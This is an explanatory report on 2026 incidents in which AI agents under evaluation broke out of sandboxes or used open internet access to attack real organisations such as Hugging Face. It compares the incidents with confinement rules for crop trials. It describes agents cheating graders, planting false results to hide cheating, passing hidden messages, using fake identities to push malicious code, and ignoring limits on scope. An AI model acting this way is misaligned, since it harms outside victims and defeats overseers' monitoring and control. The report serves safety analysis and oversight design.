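An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts detected the intrusion within about two days. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model the agents ran on.

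OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network and had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Investigators then found credentials for Hugging Face's systems among files that the agents had stored on an outside service.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Matching these traces tied the intrusion to one source, as an event-specific test does for a crop, but the companies had to compare their evidence first.

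At OpenAI, the alert came eight days after the intrusion began, and the link was made after nine days. OpenAI took about 55 days from the sighting in late May to understand how serious the problem was.

Agents work so fast that nine days is a long time. OpenAI found that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so even a one-day lag would have been too long to prevent it.

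OpenAI also took more than five hours to act on the final alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

### The damage

Agents ran commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Some agents copied private data into public datasets on the site. One agent changed a private code collection, but the change never reached the live software.

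Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it found nothing wrong when it checked the software it distributes. When it disclosed the incident, it was still investigating whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

The agents also affected other companies' customers. One agent took control of an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents then used the application to launch part of the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

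Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. The incident disrupted research, but OpenAI says it did not affect customers' data or the operation of its products. The company stopped all work on the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of models it planned to release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run for such a model was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that month.

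### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks that left agents stuck. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the others: (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

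Many tasks may have been impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. An agent can sometimes obtain the flag another way, which may be why the share of tasks that no model had solved is smaller.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more computing effort than its products allow, and those that used more were more likely to find the message board and join in. The trouble in May had also begun with tasks that agents could not complete, because they had no permitted way to reach the files they needed. Customers sometimes set impossible tasks too, so agents can face this pressure outside tests.

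Training had reinforced cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

Most of the agents involved already had the correct flag, which they had worked out by cheating within hours of setting up the new message board. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Instead of submitting it, they broke into another company, largely to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag they already had.

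### How sharing turns one breach into hundreds

The agents' chances of escaping were not independent, because one agent's discovery could help all the others.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, and on average only one does. If the first to succeed tells the rest and they all follow, the chance of a breach is the same, but any breach involves all 1,000 agents.

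Sharing can also make the first breach more likely. Suppose escaping requires finding three separate flaws, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 such agents does is about 0.1 per cent. If the 1,000 agents pool what they find, they have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finding all three. These figures are illustrative, but for the same reason, testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate the risk of running them together.

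Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of others were targeting the company too. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

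Agents also took instructions from one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

On 19 July, a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. The leftover material caused trouble after the original trial had ended, much as volunteer plants can when they grow from seed left by an earlier crop.

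### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have prevented or detected much of this. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents attack computer systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products. A model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked.

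OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says the version of the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about hacking and cheating. But OpenAI made these checks after the incident, described some of them as preliminary, and used what it had learned to make its monitoring more sensitive to this behaviour. A day's warning would have helped only if someone had stopped the tests, and staff did not do so after the alert on 27 June. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave a few dangerous agents among tens of thousands, with the rest ready to copy them.

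OpenAI switched off the classifiers to measure the agents' full capability, because the classifiers would have blocked the tasks. That reason does not apply to the missing monitors, which could have alerted staff without changing what the agents could do. OpenAI has since required such monitoring in similar tests of its most capable models.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board.

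They concluded that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and usually joined it anyway. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Others set narrower limits. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulative.

In its first account, in July, OpenAI said that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that this was the main aim of only about 30 per cent. Around 60 per cent mainly aimed to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

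At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false results that agents had inserted to test ways of hiding their cheating. All the examples the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scoring program. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human.

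OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They studied the period up to 13 July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, although the investigators said they had noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call the work independent because OpenAI had this control.

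There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They caught it making errors and warned that its summaries might be too charitable. This matters most for the conclusion about deception, because a misleading summary could hide evidence of it. The numbers of agents and messages are easier to check against the records.

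The investigators were also not asked whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios.

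## The Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents, 2026

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed test environment before they could attack Hugging Face. In two other groups of hacking tests that year, the agents already had internet access. Anthropic had incorrectly told its models that they had no internet access, and in seven runs they broke into real organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left internet access on without specifying what its agents must not do there. In ten of its runs, agents took actions on the internet that were outside their task, and some of these actions targeted real people.

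### A closed network that was open

Anthropic's agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which, like OpenAI's tests, required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built the environments. Anthropic's instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but did not list the systems an agent could attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on without either of them knowing.

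The limit on internet access therefore existed only in the instructions. Both companies thought the network was closed, so they had little reason to watch for traffic leaving it. The false statement may also have encouraged the attacks, since an agent told that it is in a sealed simulation has some reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach, Anthropic began reviewing its old tests and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in six of 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI's disclosure had led to Anthropic's discovery, much as the search for LibertyLink rice 601 uncovered rice 604.

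### The incident that the first review missed

A fourth incident had occurred in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the many transcripts quickly for runs with possible internet access. The search missed a group of transcripts from runs that did have access, including the one from January. APHIS had a similar gap in its inspections because it chose field trials to inspect from a list that left out unreported plantings.

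| Model | Runs | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
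| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

The damage included stolen login details and, in one Opus 4.7 run, the apparent deletion of a user's account. Anthropic believes all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. The public library that hosted the software removed it within an hour.

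Several of the agents had run out of permitted ways to finish. The Opus 4.6 agent had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going, and it tried seven more times. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 had already taken about 1,800 actions against the correct target without success. OpenAI's agents had also caused the most trouble on tasks that no model had solved.

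After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search recovered all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A method that missed 30 per cent of incidents would still have a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴) of finding all four. METR (2026) also reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat any initial scan as provisional.

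### AISI: internet access left on deliberately

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The institute had also switched off the developers' classifiers.

The sandbox protecting AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the agents broke an unwritten limit on how they would use the internet. AISI had not told them to avoid real people or outside organisations because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It had also considered open internet access an acceptable risk for those models, and it acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions,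 and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off too.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, and sent deceptive messages to people connected with the project. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

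A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to it. The agent also left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. As in the OpenAI case, agents meant to work separately could build on one another's misconduct, this time through a public website.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

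The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went undetected for up to three days. Detection was much faster than at Anthropic, but AISI was partly lucky. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and AISI's general security monitoring picked up an unusual kind of traffic. An agent that used only ordinary connections, which AISI had permitted, might have escaped notice for longer.

AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, because the outcome had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. The institute then began checking its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that this review covered about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages.

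### Why the two breach rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first review found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8 per cent. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but this ratio does not measure the relative danger of the tests.

Much of the gap may arise because all of AISI's runs had internet access, while many of those Anthropic counted may never have had a working connection. Anthropic included every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained access. If only 1,000 of these runs had a working connection, the rate among them would be 0.6 per cent, and if only 100 did, it would be 6 per cent.

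The wider scan shows the same difficulty. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1.5 per 100 million. Counting more transcripts did not make Anthropic's agents any safer, and about 98 per cent of the extra ones showed no sign of internet access.

The organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, while AISI counted any action outside the scope of the task, even if it failed. The most serious attempts AISI recorded did fail, so Anthropic's definition would probably have excluded most of AISI's cases.

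The mix of models matters as well. AISI's overall figure combines very different results:

| Model in AISI's tests | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, its rate would have been more than twice as high. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered several models and a much wider range of tasks. Some of AISI's tasks also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed.

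AISI's ten runs were not independent either, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The 19 actions it catalogued were even more closely connected, and most came from one agent's sustained effort. As with other evaluation runs, neither rate is an estimate of how often a customer's agent would attack someone.

### Whether the network or the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs an agent, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had reasonably assumed that real systems were part of it. It thought clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

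By September, Anthropic had changed its view and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its fuller assessment identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly made that judgement in only about 1 per cent of its actions during the original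 run. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while carrying out the task.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, after adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, roughly as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route.

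A weakness of these replays is that they begin partway through a run, after the model has already made many choices. Anthropic also relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. It trusted comparisons between versions of the same replay more than any single percentage.

Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the agent interacted with the company's system fell from 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining interactions were reading pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

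In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the research model, which stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further set of ten actions had the same independent chance, the model would need more than 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. It might never stop if the same cause made it continue every time.

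The research model behaved better when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. Anthropic replayed the run with those instructions, starting from the point where the model discovered that its target had shut down. The model gave up within four turns every time.

Instructions about scope were less dependable. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. That fell to 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A rule stated at the start might have kept the model from choosing a harmful plan, but these results suggest that AISI could not have relied on one for a run lasting more than a day. They also support IMDA's advice to enforce limits through a system's configuration wherever possible.

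### How training may have contributed

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that taught it to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

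A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1.

Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet remains uncertain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of training or because they recognise tests.

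### What the AISI case adds to the dispute

AISI initially pointed to causes including the open internet, difficult or faulty tasks and the agents' persistence. In October, AISI (2026) added that alignment failures had contributed. It also maintained that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

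This weakens Anthropic's first explanation. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so a mistaken promise of a closed network cannot account for what they did. Internet access also did not lead to misconduct by itself. Five of the seven models had the same access and took no unsanctioned actions, although their 44 combined runs are a small sample.

There is still a good case for prioritizing network isolation. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the supply of evaluations, because the same partner had built all four environments. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also uncovered a similar case involving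 OpenAI, whose models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name. If different AI companies relied on the same flawed set-up, one would expect repeated faults at one evaluator.

The agents could reach outsiders because the network was open, and some of them attacked because of how the models behaved. For tests, closing the network is a more dependable remedy than changing the models' behaviour, but it is harder to apply to agents whose ordinary work requires the internet. Both organisations have since tightened their rules for running tests.

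For those agents, developers also need monitors that can recognise misconduct. In Anthropic's assessment, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents.

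## Which crop-trial rules carry over to AI agents

Six rules for confined crop trials each have a plausible counterpart for AI agents. The rules on machinery and leftover seed fit best, because agents spread through a shared service and reused what earlier agents had left behind. The rule on isolation distance needs the most adapting, because pollen thins out with distance across a field and nothing equivalent happens in a computer network.

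Versions of several of these rules came into use in August 2026. The EU began to apply Article 60 of its AI Act, which governs real-world trials of certain high-risk AI systems. On 26 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, included practices for outside evaluators.

| Crop rule | Counterpart for AI agents | Who requires it | Fit with the 2026 incidents |
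|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation distance | Separate networks and accounts | OpenAI and Anthropic, for high-risk tests | Good, if staff check for hidden connections |
| Dedicated machinery | No services shared between runs | OpenAI and Anthropic, in part | Very good |
| Checks for volunteers | Revoking credentials and removing leftover files and accounts | No routine requirement in the August announcements | Very good |
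| Event-specific tests | Identifiers and logs that let outsiders trace an agent | The EU numbers each covered trial, but not each agent | Partial, because agents can disguise their traffic |
| Self-reporting | Prompt reports of breaches | The EU, for serious incidents in covered trials | Partial, because some developers noticed late |
| Inspection | Outside access to systems and records | The EU, for covered trials; otherwise by agreement | Good, if inspectors arrive before a breach |

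### Separate networks and accounts

Isolation between computers depends on whether a connection joins them, not on how far apart they are. The nearest equivalent of a wider gap between fields is a larger number of independent barriers.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to stricter practices. Under these practices, the agent runs by default in a sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators verify the set-up before every evaluation.

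This check would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out. The company has now built controls meant to prevent any single compromised machine or service from opening a route to the internet or another internal network. This approach matches the National Academies' advice to crop developers.

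Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model attack its own sandbox before the test begins. They do this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. A crop developer has no comparable way to test a field. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 1 per cent, because at a 1 per cent rate there is about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that all 300 would fail. At that rate, 10,000 runs with one attempt each would produce about 100 escapes.

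When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its assignment. In July, AISI had left the internet open without anyone watching the runs.

Ordinary customers do not have to follow these practices when they use a model with its safeguards on. Many could not, because a browser agent needs internet access to work. Separate accounts are a more practical barrier for them. Someone trying Claude for Chrome could give it a spare email account with nothing valuable in it, so that a successful attack would expose very little.

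### Services shared between runs

Developers of drug-producing crops must reserve planters and harvesters for a trial until an inspector has checked that the machines are clean. AI developers need a similar rule for services that link agents' sandboxes, as OpenAI's package service did.

Anthropic has retired some of its shared internal services and requires services to verify one another's identity before communicating. OpenAI is moving model-written programs, and other software that an agent could use its output to take over, into more isolated sandboxes.

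Neither company has promised a separate copy of every service for every run, which could be expensive with tens of thousands of agents. A cheaper option is a service that agents can read from but not write to. Agents could still fetch software packages but would find it much harder to leave notes for one another. Developers would also have to look for less obvious places where agents can write, since OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names.

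### Credentials and accounts left behind

After a corn trial, staff look for volunteers, plants that sprout from leftover seed, at least every 30 days. Corn usually takes about two months to flower, so a monthly check should find a plant before it can spread pollen. The same principle applies to AI agents on a much shorter timetable. A password left over from one test works immediately, so staff need to replace it before the next.

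Agents in the OpenAI and AISI tests used keys and accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed a routine search for anything agents leave behind among the measures they announced in August.

The crop rules offer one model for such a search. During the monitoring period, a developer may sow only plants that look different from the trial crop, so that volunteer plants from the trial stand out. An AI developer could similarly leave a test network idle for a while, so that any new message or login would be suspicious. This would reveal a program that was still running but not a stolen key that no one had used yet, so staff would also have to replace every credential that an agent could have read.

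Credentials that expire after a few hours would make the job easier, much as seed that cannot sprout would mean fewer volunteer plants. Anthropic has taken a related step by reducing the number of people and programs with permanent access to its models and to customers' data.

A developer cannot control some leftovers, just as a seed company cannot weed someone else's field. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed on the internet and shared them with other agents. OpenAI could not have revoked the credentials in advance.

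Cleaning up too quickly can also destroy evidence. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt the package service, and the rice breeders in Louisiana kept no samples from the years that mattered most. AI developers could keep a copy of logs and messages where no agent can read or change it, much as crop developers can keep ground seed.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

Hugging Face had no equivalent of an event-specific test in July, and learned whose agents had attacked it only after comparing evidence with OpenAI.

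A program outside the sandbox could add a basic identifier, made up of a run number and a contact address, to every request the agent sends to the internet. The owner of a website under attack could then report the number to the developer, who would stop the run and check what else the agent had done. The program has to be outside the sandbox because otherwise the agent could remove the identifier.

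Even this label could disappear if the agent took an indirect route, whereas an engineered plant keeps its inserted DNA wherever it grows. One of AISI's agents used a network that hides the origin of traffic, and OpenAI's agents launched part of their attack from a Modal customer's application. Detailed logs are therefore at least as important as labels, because a developer can search them for a victim's address.

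Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing. They distinguish three settings: one organisation governs the agents, several organisations govern them under shared rules, or the agents operate on the open internet with no central authority. The available controls, and who can use them, differ in each setting. A company can easily require identifiers on its own network, where it already knows whose agents they are. Identifiers would be more useful on the open internet, but nobody there can require everyone to use them.

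The EU has taken a small step by giving each trial under Article 60 a single EU-wide number. Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires developers to give participants this number and a contact for further information. But outsiders are more likely than participants to need help identifying an agent, and they can't use the number unless the agent's traffic includes it.

### Reporting a breach and stopping the agent

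A US crop developer must tell APHIS about a suspected escape immediately, even if it has done no harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. In a trial the Act covers, a near miss might therefore go unreported, for example when an agent tries to plant malicious code and a maintainer rejects it. The crop rule is better here because a near miss can reveal weak confinement before anyone is harmed.

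One developer's report can also help uncover breaches at other developers, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. Regulators could encourage developers to report early by reducing penalties, as the EPA did for Syngenta.

A company can report a breach only if its staff recognise it. After missing early warnings, OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in an evaluation.

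If these monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests. The rule might have made less difference on 27 June, when staff traced the alert to the agents but let the run continue, because the outcome would have depended on how severe they considered the alert.

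Anthropic has automated the first response with a new classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators are expected to use a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise and can end a run that exceeds it.

The companies also paused some work while they made these changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in mid-August many OpenAI projects involving hacking or its forthcoming Astra model were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

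### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Someone inspecting an AI test can have much better evidence than someone inspecting a crop trial, because computers can record every action an agent takes, but the number of records makes them difficult to review. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally used automated tools to review only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the tests. If six runs contain a breach and a company reviews a random 1 per cent of all runs, it has about a 6 per cent chance of reviewing any of them.

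Timing also matters. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two groups could explain much of what had happened, but they came too late to warn OpenAI about the shared service or the missing monitors.

Evaluators who already work inside a company have a better chance of doing so. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

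These evaluators probably see far more than an APHIS inspector does in a few visits to a farm. But their access depends on an agreement with the company, whereas a crop developer has to admit inspectors as a condition of its permit.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the AI Act resembles a crop permit more closely than any other AI rule in force. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. It covers trials of high-risk systems before they go on sale, outside the supervised test programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. These are unrelated to the sandboxes that agents run in.

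Suppose a company wants to test an agent that screens job applications for an employer in one EU country. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Under *Article 60*, the trial would run as follows:

1. The company submits a testing plan to the national authority that supervises products on the market, and registers the trial. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law does not allow approval by silence.
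2. The company and the employer sign an agreement on their responsibilities. Both must provide qualified people to oversee the agent.
3. Applicants give informed consent before taking part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.
4. The trial lasts up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
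5. The company makes sure that people can reverse or disregard the agent's decisions.
6. If a serious incident occurs, the company reports it and takes immediate action to limit the harm. If it cannot do so, it suspends or ends the trial. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the agent.

The authority can inspect the trial without warning, remotely or in person. The company is liable for damage under existing EU and national law.

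By contrast, a crop developer who submits a notification cannot plant until APHIS answers. Treating silence as approval protects companies from slow officials, but a trial may then start before anyone has read the plan. That risk is realistic, since APHIS once approved notifications without reading the containment plans.

The condition on reversing decisions has no counterpart in a crop permit, because nobody can retrieve pollen once it has spread. The condition suits an agent that ranks job applications better than one that sends money or handles secrets, because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant but can't undo the leak of a file. Consent is also limited, because it covers only the people who take part. Hugging Face never agreed to OpenAI's test, and Oregon's irrigation districts never agreed to have engineered grass in their canals.

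*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, amended these rules. Article 60 now also covers AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Each country can decide whether to set up its own testing scheme for another group of products, which includes machinery and vehicles. The text in *AI Act Documents* applies most of Article 60's conditions to these schemes but omits the one on reversing decisions, perhaps because nobody can undo a car's movement.

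The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products. Until then, a company may face stricter conditions for testing a recruitment agent than for selling one. The postponed chapter also contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how authorities will apply Article 60 in the meantime.

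If the same company makes an agent and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the agent, rather than a national authority doing so. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to keep data that an investigation might need. The office has up to five years after an infringement ends to impose a fine. That limit would have been too short for the engineered wheat in Oregon, which a farmer found about 12 years after the last trials in the state.

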